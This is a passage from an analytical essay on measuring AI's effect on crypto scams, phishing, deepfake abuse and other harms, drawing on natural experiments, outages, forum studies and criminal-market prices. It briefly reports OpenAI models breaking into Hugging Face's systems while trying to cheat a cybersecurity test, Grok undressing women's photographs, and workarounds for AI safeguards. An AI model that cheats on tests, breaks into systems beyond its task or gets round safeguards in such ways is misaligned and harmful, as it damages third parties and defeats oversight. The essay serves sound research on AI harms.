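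Those same figures make a large AI effect on crypto scams harder to believe. BitcoinAbuse received nearly 1,300 reports a week in 2022 and about half as many in the first five months of 2023, when Chainabuse's reports were supposedly far above trend. Some people had probably switched to Chainabuse, the newer site. The comparison is rough because BitcoinAbuse did not check submissions. More than half of the 43,693 reports that Gomez and colleagues labelled described no abuse, and many were advertisements. Their sample over-represents text that was posted many times, so the share in the whole database may be lower. Still, part of the fall in 2023 could be a fall in spam. Chainabuse does remove spam, according to TRM Labs' *Verifying the accuracy of reported information*, so adding the two sites' reports together mixes counts made by different rules.

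Scammers' revenue doesn't show a jump either. Trend Micro's *Crypto Crime 2024 Report Part I* says that revenue from crypto scams fell by 29.2% in 2023. Such figures are provisional, because investigators keep identifying criminals' accounts for years afterwards. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* raised the company's estimate of all illicit cryptocurrency payments in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year. A revision of that size could turn the fall into a rise, so the early figure is only weak evidence against an increase.

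The crypto and IP results are poor evidence for the size of AI's contribution. The crypto result has at least three plausible explanations besides AI, and the IP result lacks a believable mechanism. ChatGPT may still have affected either series.

### Placebo dates and control series

Researchers can also rerun the analysis with the break set at other dates. If they try 30 dates on which nothing relevant happened, and six produce steps as large as the real one, then steps of that size are common in the series and the real one is weak evidence that AI had an effect. For crypto scams, they could try 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. If the lines fit better with the break there, FTX becomes the likelier cause. Researchers could also search by computer for the date that fits best. If that date fell in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, it would rule out ChatGPT as the main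 explanation.

The AbuseIPDB series is too short to test many false break dates. Each one needs enough data before and after it, and the series has only 48 weeks before the real break. Dates after November 2022 are poor placebos because AI may already have affected the counts.

In the second test, researchers compare the harm with a control series that shares its rival causes but that AI should hardly affect. Chainabuse users, for example, report many kinds of crime, and a chatbot helps someone who runs romance scams much more than someone who has found a victim's password in an old leak. Suppose that reports of romance scams rose 76% above trend and reports of stolen passwords rose 60%. The site's growth and the collapse of FTX could have raised both, and the ratio, 1.76/1.60, leaves a 10% increase that might be due to AI. Even this assumes that the rival causes affected both kinds of report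 equally, which may be false for FTX.

Luu and Samuel mention that a control series would strengthen this kind of analysis, but their main models don't include one. For AbuseIPDB, a simpler remedy would be to count only reports from users who were active in every month of the study, so that new users could not add to the total. Researchers would need the site's own records to do this.

### A clear excess in something other than harm

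A much clearer excess appeared in 2026 in the number of serious software security flaws made public. When somebody finds a flaw, the software's maker usually lists it in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Epoch AI, a research group, counts the entries rated high or critical from 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Linux. Before April 2026, the record for a single month was about 490. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit such flaws on its own. The organisations published about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July.

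The rise is visible without a regression. If June and July would otherwise have matched the previous record month, 68% of June's entries and 80% of July's are excess. An ordinary month would have been below that record, so the true shares are probably higher. The design also avoids several of the problems with AbuseIPDB. The list of organisations is fixed, so new reporters cannot inflate the count. The mechanism is known too, because Anthropic and OpenAI both started programmes that use their models to find flaws in important software before criminals do.

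Some of the excess may have causes other than the models' capabilities. Epoch AI notes that people may also have become more interested in looking for flaws, and that later corrections change the historical counts. One correction raised the old record from roughly 440 to 490. That change is small compared with new counts of three and five times the record, but it is large enough to obscure an effect of 10%.

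The series counts discoveries of flaws that were already in the software, not the harm done through them. If defenders find a flaw first and users install the repair, attackers lose an opportunity, and AI has prevented harm. But once a flaw is published, attackers know where to look and can use it against everyone who is slow to install the repair. The same 2,500 entries could therefore accompany either fewer break-ins or more. Determining which occurred would require a series of successful attacks, ideally one that separates attacks through newly published flaws from the rest.

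Epoch AI also describes an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI's models, trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models chained together at least three previously unknown flaws. This is strong evidence that models can carry out serious attacks, but a single break-in during a test provides almost no evidence about how many more attacks criminals make.

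### The argument from a missing jump

In a May 2025 essay, Malcolm Murray asked where all the AI-enabled cybercrime was. Experts he had surveyed the year before had forecast large increases by then. Losses reported to the FBI were rising, but he saw no "exponential hump" that AI might have caused.

Murray considers six explanations. He thinks it unlikely that safeguards are keeping criminals off the models, since people keep finding ways around the safeguards and open models have few controls. He also rejects the idea that criminals are all waiting for the right moment, and the idea that adoption is slow, since ChatGPT gained a million users in five days. He finds it more plausible that models do worse in messy real systems than on tests, that ordinary cybercrime is already so profitable that changing it isn't worth the trouble, and that AI helps with only some steps in an attack.

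These explanations all accept that AI's effect was small. It may well have been in early 2025, but the lack of a jump in reported losses is weaker evidence of this than it seems. Reported losses grew by at least 21% in every year from 2020 to 2025. If AI had gradually raised them by 20% over three years, or about 6% a year, growth in the last of those years would have been 26% instead of 19%. That difference would not be noticeable on a chart of such an irregular series.

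The lack of a jump does count against a large and sudden effect. Reported losses rose by about 21% in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. If AI had doubled losses that year, they would have fallen by about 40% without it, which is very hard to believe after two years of rapid growth. A slower doubling is harder to rule out. Losses in 2025 were about twice those in 2022, so AI could have doubled them by then if they would otherwise have stayed at their 2022 level. That baseline, shown in the first row of the table of FBI losses, is unlikely, but we cannot rule it out from the totals alone.

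Murray's case against slow adoption is also unconvincing. Criminals can open an account in a minute, but reorganising their business around a new tool can take years. Murray himself compares them to factory owners, who needed decades to rearrange their factories for electricity. Such slow reorganisation is a form of slow adoption, and it would make the trend in losses bend gradually instead of jump.

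A flat total may also result from two large effects that cancel out. If AI let criminals steal 20% more while AI-based payment checks cut losses by a sixth, the total would not change. Total losses show only the net effect, so estimating the gross effect requires other evidence. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* suggests watching for AI-generated code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in the labour market for fraud.

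The argument is even weaker for suicide. In the earlier example, chatbots raised a billion users' risk by 5%, causing 4,500 more deaths a year. Those deaths would be 0.6% of the world's suicides, too few to detect in an estimate of the global total, so a steady global rate would be no evidence that chatbots are safe.

Hospital admissions for self-harm or psychosis could be more informative, because hospitals record the date of each admission and the patient's age. Suppose a country has 50,000 self-harm admissions a year among teenagers, and 70% of its teenagers use chatbots. If users and non-users start with the same risk and chatbots raise users' risk by 5%, admissions rise by 3.5%, or 1,750. Chance would typically change the total by about 300 from one year to the next, so the increase would be visible if nothing else had changed. But changes in teenagers' mental health, hospitals' admission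 rules and the way doctors record self-harm can each shift the total by a few per cent in a year. To tell such shifts from an effect of AI, researchers would need data from many earlier years, and preferably from an age group that rarely used chatbots.

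## Can bans, outages and model releases serve as experiments?

Luu and Samuel had only one series of reports for each kind of crime, so anything else that happened around the time of ChatGPT's release could explain the jumps they found. A second series helps if it covers people whose access to AI did not change. When a government or an accident cuts off one group's access to AI but not another's, economists call the event a natural experiment.

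A ban, outage or model release can serve as an experiment only if it changes access to AI suddenly and for reasons unrelated to the harm. There must also be a comparison group in which the harm would have changed by the same percentage as in the affected group if the event had not happened. Finally, the event must not affect the harm except through AI. If police raid a large gang on the day a ban begins, nobody can tell whether the raid or the ban reduced crime.

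The standard estimate is the difference-in-differences,

D = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀),

where T is the logarithm of the harm in the affected group, C is the same for the comparison group, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after the event. Logarithms turn the formula into a comparison of percentage changes, which matters when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose phishing reports rise from 10,000 to 10,100 in a country that bans a chatbot, and from 20,000 to 21,000 in the country next door. Then D = ln 1.01 − ln 1.05 = −0.039, so the ban reduced phishing by about 3.8%. Anyone who looked only at the first country would have seen a 1% rise.

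Researchers can check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the event, but they have to assume that the groups would have continued to do so without it.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company collected personal data. It restored access on 28 April (Bolici, Varone and Diana, *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, 2024). The dispute was unrelated to Italians' productivity, and people in neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could use the block to estimate ChatGPT's effect on productivity, and did so within three weeks of its start.

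Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They report that Italian users' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the block and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians looked for ways around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, were 52 percentage points above their expected level on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the week. Use of a hard-to-block version of Tor, which also hides a user's location, rose by about 9%.

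The 50% refers to a narrow measure of output, the chance that a user published a finished version of a program (a "release") on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the ban lowered that chance by 1.2 percentage points from its normal 2.4%, with a 95% interval from roughly a 10% fall to a 90% fall. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change in this group, and users who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any of the four. With eight comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is about one in three if the comparisons are independent. One check supports the result, because the ban had practically no effect on GitHub actions that a chatbot doesn't make easier, such as adding a colleague to a project.

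Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that output fell because programmers spent two days finding ways around the block. If so, the 50% drop measures the effect of an interruption and is weak evidence of how much programmers would produce if ChatGPT had never existed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and found no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced users became 8% to 9% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users produced about as much as before but resolved fewer bug reports and similar issues. They suggest that ChatGPT in early 2023 often gave beginners faulty code, and that beginners had trouble spotting the errors and lost time fixing them.

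Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban on the same website and found that beginners suffered most from it.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | 4 working days before, 4 after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
| Output | Whether a user did any productive work that day | Number of projects, code changes and proposals per week |
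| Who counts as a beginner | Accounts opened since 2017, about half | The newest quarter of accounts |
| Effect of the ban overall | +3%, not significant | −6.4% |
| Effect on beginners | +8% to +9% | −15.2% |

A fall of 3% would fit the overall results of both studies, since the 95% interval is about −4% to +9% in one and −10% to −2% in the other. The two results for beginners, however, can't both be true of the same people.

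Neither paper resolves the disagreement, and the length of the period studied can't fully explain it. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few because software takes weeks to design, write and test, but they estimate a fall of about 8% in the first week of the ban. The measure of output could also matter, because a beginner who makes three changes in a day instead of ten still counts as active in the first study but loses 70% of their output in the second. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar results when they count actions. The different definitions of a beginner might shrink an effect by mixing in more experienced people, but they are unlikely to turn a fall into a rise.

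The assumption of parallel paths is also weaker than it looks. Bonabi and colleagues estimated the gap between Italian developers and the others for each week, and no gap before the ban was statistically significant. But compared with the last week before the ban, Italian output was about 6% higher in the first two weeks of the study, and the lead then faded. An effect that ended when access returned still fits the whole period better than a continuation of this trend, though the 6.4% is not a precise measurement of that effect. A straight line through the eight weeks before the ban, extended into April, predicts an average shortfall of about 5%, which is what occurred, so the trend could explain April without any effect from the ban. But the same line predicts a shortfall of about 9% in the four weeks after the ban, when Italian output had returned to its old level.

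These studies measure how much code people wrote, not harm. Even with tens of thousands of users and a public record of everything they did, two careful teams disagree about whether the effect on beginners was positive or negative, so measuring an effect on crime will be even harder.

### Why a national ban tells us less about crime

A national ban restricts AI use by people in that country, but the country's crime statistics also include victims of attackers abroad. Suppose a tenth of the phishing that reaches Italians comes from Italy, and a ban halves those senders' use of AI. AI use behind phishing against Italians then falls by only 5%. If the same senders also target French victims, phishing in France falls slightly too, which further shrinks the difference between the two countries.

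Criminals are also well placed to evade a ban. Bolici and colleagues read 750 Italian posts about the suspension and found 17 that explained how to get around it with a VPN, 14 that said the writer was using one, and 11 that advertised other chatbots. Many fraudsters already hide their location, so the block would hardly have affected them. Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit this problem by studying only the first week, assuming that few people had a VPN so soon, but searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day. Switching models has also become much easier since the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT had few serious rivals in Europe. A ban on one company's model today would leave offenders with several others, and with open-weight models that no government can switch off.

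The ban may also affect the harm in ways other than limiting offenders' use of AI. People rushing to regain access to ChatGPT may install an unsafe VPN, or a fake one that steals their passwords, which would add to cybercrime without any offender using AI. Victims also lose access, so a bookkeeper can no longer ask ChatGPT whether a suspicious invoice looks genuine. The estimate is therefore closer to a net effect than to the gross effect of offenders' use, although the ban would not stop the filters and payment checks that banks and mail providers run.

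Researchers can also make the comparison within one country. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. A similar study of crime could use the misuse of stolen card numbers, which needs no fluent text, as a control for phishing. But foreign offenders, VPNs and rival models would weaken this design just as much.

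### From a partial loss of access to AI's whole contribution

Suppose that a ban nonetheless cuts offenders' use of AI by 20%, and that phishing falls by 1% relative to the comparison group. The ban removed a fifth of the use, so removing all of it would reduce phishing by

1% ÷ 20% = 5%.

This 5% estimates C, AI's contribution, because it is the share of present harm that would disappear without AI. Multiplying the 1% by five also multiplies its standard error by five, so a standard error of 0.4 percentage points would become 2 points, giving a 95% interval of about 1% to 9%.

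Getting an error that small would take many reports, because difference-in-differences compares four counts (two groups, before and after) and chance affects all of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% fall, researchers would need over 300,000 phishing reports in each count, even if the reports were independent. The FBI receives about a million complaints a year for all types of crime across the United States.

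The 20% is uncertain too. If the true cut was 10%, the same 1% fall implies that C is 10%, and if it was 40%, C is 2.5%. Researchers could estimate the cut by running a detector on malicious email before and during the ban, but they would have to use the relative drop in the AI-written share. A drop from 50% to 30% is 20 percentage points but a relative cut of 40%, so the right multiplier is 2.5.

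The calculation also assumes that the AI use that stopped was typical of all AI use, which is probably false. People who give up when a website stops working tend to be casual users, while a gang whose business depends on a model will find another way to use it. In that case the true value is above 5%. Offenders can also keep sending messages they wrote with AI before the ban, which again makes the estimate too low. But a ban also disrupts people's work for a few days, as it may have done for Italian programmers, which makes the estimate too high.

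Even a perfectly enforced ban could have no detectable effect if few offenders rely on AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* found that early adoption was mostly in existing large-scale, low-profit schemes and in automating routine work. It also found that AI had done little to lower the skill needed for criminal coding.

### Other sudden changes in access

Service outages happen much more often than bans. On 19 February 2025, many ChatGPT conversations failed for 91 minutes. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) attributes the failures to a misconfigured internal experiment that flooded its servers with traffic. This outage is useful as a natural experiment because its cause had nothing to do with what users were doing. An outage caused by heavy demand is less useful, because crime might also be higher at busy times.

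An outage usually affects every country at once, so the natural comparison is with the same hours on other days. Investigators could also compare countries where the outage fell at different local times, if they knew where each fraud came from. The February outage began at 6:48 p.m. in Nigeria and 12:48 a.m. in Cambodia, so it should have interrupted more people in one country than in the other.

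The most likely flaw in using outages as experiments is that offenders wait them out. A fraudster who can't write a message at seven writes it at nine, and the day's total doesn't change. Pooling many outages reduces chance errors but doesn't fix this problem. IsDown's *OpenAI ChatGPT Outage History* lists 103 outages since October 2025, at least one of which affected only the making of spreadsheets and slideshows. Even if all had been complete failures lasting an hour, they would add up to little more than four days. Outages therefore suit harms that respond within minutes, and would show no effect on investment fraud, which can take months to complete. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* uses unexpected ChatGPT outages to study small investors who follow similar AI advice, and concludes that the resulting herding adds a risk that investors cannot diversify away.

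The release of an open-weight model gives people access that nobody can later take away. To estimate its effect, one could compare crimes that hosted models refuse to assist, such as writing malware, with crimes that need only innocent-looking requests, such as a polite email about an invoice. Offenders who need only innocent-looking requests gain little from an open model, because hosted models already served them. But offenders do not start using a model on the day it comes out. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the underground forum Dread, sorted posts by stage of the crime. Posts about carrying out a fraud first mentioned AI 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and posts about extracting the money first did so after 27 months. Only 8 of more than 1,000 entries in these two stages mention AI, whereas discussion of tools and techniques had included it even before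 ChatGPT. By the time a release affects victims, several newer models will have come out, and their effects will overlap with those of the original release.

Companies can also restrict access by tightening a model's safeguards. In the winter of 2025–26, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, edited photographs of women on the social network X to undress them. The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women there within a few days. X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January and announced further technical restrictions on 14 January. According to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell from around half at the end of December to below 10% on 13 and 14 January.

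A drop that large is hard to explain by chance, but it happened only on X. CIR's *Grok’d* found that anyone could still make such images on Grok's own website without logging in, and that on the day the paywall began, CIR's analysts needed 15 minutes to find two workarounds for making child abuse material. Euronews (2026) reports that the overwhelming majority of 2,000 Grok conversations from 19 January still depicted nudity or sexual activity. This figure and the drop on X are both based on shares, so they don't show how many images people made in total.

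Comparing Grok with other image generators can mislead because users who leave Grok may move to them. If 1,000 abusive images disappear from X and 1,000 more appear elsewhere, a difference-in-differences estimate would show a large benefit even though the total hasn't changed. A company could get a better estimate by introducing a new safeguard for a random half of its accounts first, but it would still need a way to learn what harm the users in each half went on to do.

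That difficulty also arises with mass account bans. A company can compare the people it banned with people it investigated and narrowly decided not to ban, who should be fairly similar. But it can't see either group's victims, and someone who has lost an account can open another or go to a competitor. Comparing banned users with their own earlier behaviour would be worse, because companies tend to notice offenders at their most active, and many would have slowed down without a ban.

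Differences between languages offer a slower kind of experiment. Foreign fraudsters once wrote clumsy Finnish, and language models let them write it well. If AI matters, fraud against Finnish speakers should have grown faster since 2022 than fraud against English speakers, whom fraudsters could already address fluently. AI may also have raised fraud in English, so the comparison captures only the extra effect of better translation. If AI raised fraud by 30% in Finnish and 10% in English, the estimate would be 1.3/1.1, or an 18% rise. Displacement is probably the worst flaw. A gang that switches from British victims to Finnish ones raises one count and lowers the other, so the estimate counts the move twice. Finnish banks and police may also have changed their practices over several years, which is a smaller concern when an event lasts a month.

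### The closest study of a harm

No published study appears to have used a loss of AI access to measure fraud or phishing. The nearest equivalent for a harm to individuals is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which studies faked sexual images of real people made without their consent. It examines two events a week apart. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes publishing such images a federal crime. On 5 May MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sharing them, shut down.

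They counted weekly activity from November 2024 to September 2025 on three other websites, each with sections for different kinds of pornography. For each section where they expected deepfakes, they used a method called synthetic control to find the weighted mix of other sections that best matched its weekly counts before the events. They used this mix to estimate what would have happened without the events. To judge whether a gap between the section and its mix could be chance, they repeated the exercise for each of the other sections, as if it had been the one affected, and ranked the results by how much the match worsened after the events.

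| Site and section | Average weekly gap after the events | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI: posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes and AI: new contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": new contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
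| 4chan, adult requests: posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% asked other users to make deepfakes, often of a classmate, colleague or girlfriend. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the shutdown mainly moved activity to other sites without reducing it.

The results are good evidence that activity on these sites did not fall, but weaker evidence that the two events caused it to rise. The gap on Website A began to open in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the law or reacted to a British one whose deadline fell on 16 March. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so its count was still recovering when the study's "after" period began. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts over seven years, or about 130 a week. Its users could not have supplied even Website A's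 737 extra posts a week unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier by the end.

Another possible cause is the continued improvement of image generators. Better generators would add posts to the AI sections and leave most other kinds of pornography unchanged, so the synthetic control estimate would include their whole effect in that of the law and the shutdown. The pattern on Website B fits this explanation. Posts rose under "AI-generated", a label that also covers pictures of invented people, but did not change significantly under "Fakes" or "Celebrities", which cover pictures of real people. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that users may just have changed the labels they chose. A section restricted to AI images of invented people would make a better comparison, because the same generators would add posts to it, while the new law and the loss of MrDeepfakes should hardly affect it.

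## Do prices and volumes in criminal markets reveal AI's effect?

Bans and shutdowns are rare, but criminals trade phishing pages, malware, stolen card numbers and forged passports every day. If AI makes one of these cheaper to produce, its price should fall and criminals should buy more of it. A researcher could then see AI's effect in prices and sales without working out who had used AI.

To judge whether AI has lowered the price of a criminal product, a researcher needs to know the number sold as well as the price. Suppose the price of a phishing kit (a copy of a bank's login page, with software that collects the passwords) drops from $100 to $70. Sellers may have used AI to write kits faster. Or banks may have improved their login checks, so that stolen passwords became less useful and sellers had to cut prices to find buyers. Criminals would buy more kits than before in the first case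 and fewer in the second.

| Price | Number sold | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Production became cheaper |
| Falls | Falls | Demand weakened |
| Rises | Rises | Demand grew |
| Rises | Falls | Production became harder, for example after arrests |

Revenue is a poor substitute for the number of phishing kits sold. If each 1% cut in price raises sales by about 1.5%, a 30% cut raises the number of kits sold by 71% and sellers' revenue by 20%. If each 1% cut raises sales by only 0.5%, the same 30% cut still raises the number sold by 20%, but revenue falls by 16%, so someone who tracked only revenue would see the market shrink while phishing grew.

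Even if kit prices fall and sales rise, AI may not be the cause, because someone may have leaked a popular kit that others now resell cheaply. Researchers could compare kit prices with the price of a service that AI hardly helps, such as flooding a website with traffic until it fails. If both prices fell by 30%, AI would be an unlikely explanation.

AI should not lower every price:

| What criminals buy | Expected price if AI matters | Main complication |
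|---|---|---|
| Translation and message writing | Large fall | Offenders may stop buying it altogether |
| Phishing kits | Fall | A better kit at the old price is also a fall |
| Malware | Fall for ordinary programs | Attacks through unknown flaws have needed rare skills |
| Fake documents | Fall for images | A physical passport still needs materials and printing |
| Stolen data | Either way | AI may help thieves steal data or help buyers exploit it |
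| Scam workers' labour | Either way | AI may replace workers or make each one more productive |
| Money laundering | Rise | More stolen money needs laundering |

Nobody appears to have published a series of such prices and sales that runs from before ChatGPT to the present. The best available evidence is what criminals write about AI on their forums.

### What forum members do with AI

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, by Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas, uses CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. The researchers searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept the 97,895 threads (a post and its replies) that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

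The researchers used software to sort the threads into 122 topics, 11 of which concerned AI. These topics never had more than 100 threads in a month, which suggests modest interest, but the software missed many AI threads. On six boards devoted to AI, it failed to assign 44% of the threads to any topic.

They also read and analysed 3,203 threads. They drew 600 of these at random, half of them spread across the topics, and had a language model select the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding. About a fifth of the model's choices had nothing to do with the subject. The relevant ones made coding look like the main use of AI, but other uses were far more common in the random samples. One of the researchers then read more than 20,000 further discussions.

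The title names two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents do most of the work of a criminal business, so one person can buy and run the equivalent of a whole gang. In "Vibercrime", a milder possibility, coding assistants help beginners start and experts work faster, but criminals keep running the same kinds of business. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means getting a program by describing it in plain language.

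Hughes, Collier and Thomas found some signs of both, but concluded that even talk of vibercrime might overstate what had happened so far. Beginners gained little from coding assistants because they could already get ready-made scripts that worked. Skilled members mostly used AI in place of searching the web for error messages. AI had spread furthest in low-profit schemes that already relied on automation, such as filling websites with articles to collect advertising money, running fake social media accounts, and producing pictures and messages for romance scams. Some of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

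The advertising schemes show how prices and volumes can mislead. From 2024 onwards, forum members complained that their websites earned less, and blamed people's use of chatbots and Google's AI summaries instead of ordinary searches. They responded by using AI to produce more pages. Cheaper production alone could explain more pages and lower earnings per page, but honest people's use of AI had also weakened demand.

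The study did not track prices over time. The only price list it quotes comes from a spring 2023 advertisement that offered AI-made nude pictures of real women at $1 for one, $8 for 10, $40 for 50 and $75 for 90. The researchers suggest following such prices to see whether AI companies' safeguards work. People pay for these pictures partly because ordinary image generators refuse to make them, so better safeguards should raise the price. But stronger demand would raise it too, so this test also needs the number of pictures sold.

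The researchers already think that safeguards help. After late 2024, members complained that tricks for getting round them were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Interest in "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as built for crime, had also faded. The people behind one product admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Counting such products would overstate the supply, since an earlier study that the researchers cite found 212 services running on only eight underlying systems.

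They also draw the broader conclusion that AI had not seriously disrupted cybercrime, partly because they did not find forum members selling AI-based tools and guides. They argue that members would have sold these if AI had given criminals large gains, as they did with earlier inventions. This is reasonable evidence about people who use open forums, but weaker evidence about closed groups, which the study did not cover.

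It also covers only the period to the end of 2025, before flaw-finding models such as Claude Mythos Preview came out. The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026, which raised the total to 175,290 threads. The added seven months average about four times as many threads per month as the earlier period. Interest in AI may have surged, and threads mentioning Claude did rise quickly in early 2026, but a change in the archive's coverage could also explain part of the increase.

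### Cheats and advertised prices

Even a long series of advertised prices might not show what criminals paid. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio (2009) examined reports about chat rooms where people offered stolen card numbers for between 50 cents and $12, though some of the cards gave access to thousands of dollars. They asked why anyone would sell something worth $2,000 for 50 cents, and concluded that many sellers were "rippers", who took the money and delivered nothing useful.

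Their argument builds on the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. Suppose that goods range evenly in value from nothing to $100, that sellers will accept any price above a good's value, and that buyers would pay one and a half times that value if they knew it. At a price of $60, sellers offer only goods worth up to $60. These are worth $30 on average, so buyers will pay no more than $45. Buyers won't pay the asking price at any other level either, so nobody trades, even though every good would find a buyer if its value were known.

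Real criminals do trade, but buyers pay less because they expect to lose some of their money to cheats. Herley and Florêncio work through an example in which a genuine stolen card lets the buyer steal $35 on average. If a share s of the cards come from cheats, a purchase brings in 35 × (1 − s) dollars on average. A buyer who wants to double his money will therefore pay

price = 17.5 × (1 − s).

At a price of $3.50, s is 80%. Of every 1,000 cards sold, 200 are genuine, and cheats collect $2,800 of the $3,500 that buyers spend.

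This makes AI's effect hard to identify from these prices. Suppose AI makes it easy to write convincing fake advertisements, and the number of cards on offer doubles to 2,000 while the number of genuine ones stays at 200. Then s rises to 90%, and the price halves to $1.75. We would expect the same fall in price and rise in listings if AI had made cards easier to steal, but here thieves have stolen no more cards than before.

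Listings are also weak evidence of sales. None of the studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed recorded a completed sale of illegal goods. The security company Symantec added up asking prices of $163 million for card numbers and estimated their potential value at $5.3 billion. Herley and Florêncio assumed that a quarter of the cards sold and that buyers doubled their money. This gave $82 million, which they still thought was high. In another case, spammers sent 350 million emails and earned $2,731.88. Hiring someone to send them at an advertised rate of $80 per million would have cost $28,000.

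Criminals who find reliable partners have good reason to keep dealing with them privately. That leaves the open market with beginners, cheats, and goods that are "easy to acquire, but hard to monetize". *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* applies a similar argument to AI. Sophisticated attackers rarely discuss their methods on forums, and others may move to private channels too. If the members who gain most from AI leave first, forum discussions could become more sceptical of AI while criminals as a whole use it more.

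The objection is weaker than it was in 2009. Buyers in the chat rooms had hardly any way to check a seller's reputation, and a cheat could return under a new name. Greene (2024) argues in *Trusting the Untrustworthy* that people in illegal markets find ways to cooperate because the rewards are high. A marketplace that publishes buyers' reviews and holds each payment until the goods arrive should have fewer cheats and more meaningful prices.

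Advertised prices could also show a trend correctly if they stayed a constant multiple of real prices, but AI may change that multiple by making cheating easier. Records of completed sales, which police sometimes seize along with a marketplace, would be much better. In 2023 police took down Genesis Market, which, according to *All the Pieces Matter!*, had offered about 1.5 million stolen digital identities.

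### When criminals stop buying

AI can also remove the need to buy a service. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, Garg and Dev (2024) expect criminal groups to use language models for work they once bought from specialists, such as answering questions from ransomware victims.

Suppose criminals buy 1,000 phishing kits a year. AI then lets 600 of the buyers make their own, and 500 newcomers make kits too. Sales fall to 400, and the remaining sellers cut their prices. Criminals now use 1,500 kits, 50% more than before, even though the drops in sales and prices suggest weak demand.

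Hughes, Collier and Thomas saw something like this on the forums. When members asked for bots that could browse websites as a person would, others usually told them to use the tools that ordinary AI companies already offered, so no criminal market for such bots developed. This weakens the argument that if AI helped criminals much, they would be selling AI tools. The same forums had an active trade in resold chatbot accounts, and the price and number of those accounts may be a better measure of criminals' demand for AI.

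Few of the X users who had Grok undress women in photographs would have paid 80 cents a picture to a forum seller of fake nudes. A free tool like this could put every such seller out of business while multiplying the number of victims.

### Workers in scam compounds

Fraudsters also buy labour, or take it by force, as in the Southeast Asian compounds where trafficked people run online scams. Lukosiute and colleagues propose watching changes in this labour as a sign of AI's effect. The United Nations estimates that gangs may be forcing around 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia to do this work.

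Estimates of what the compounds earn vary enormously:

| Basis of the estimate | Revenue per year |
|---|---|
| United Nations: workforce and average takings in ten countries | $27.4–36.5 billion |
| United States Institute of Peace: $350 per worker per day | $63.9 billion |
| Reported quotas of $25,000–50,000 per worker per month | $111–300 billion |
| Ransoms and prices paid for workers | $0.7–35 billion |

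Lukosiute and colleagues calculated the last two rows themselves, using a workforce of 370,000 to 500,000. They think the quota figures are far too high, because gangs may frighten workers with quotas that the workers seldom meet. They guess that the true revenue is between $35 billion and $111 billion. Any plausible effect of AI would be too small to detect within a range that wide.

The method behind the last row might be more useful for tracking changes. Gangs sometimes sell a captive to another gang or release them for a ransom. Lukosiute and colleagues reason that a boss should demand about as much as he expects the person's work to bring in. If a captive stays for a year, their totals imply amounts from about $2,000 to $70,000 per person. They admit they have little support for the one-year assumption.

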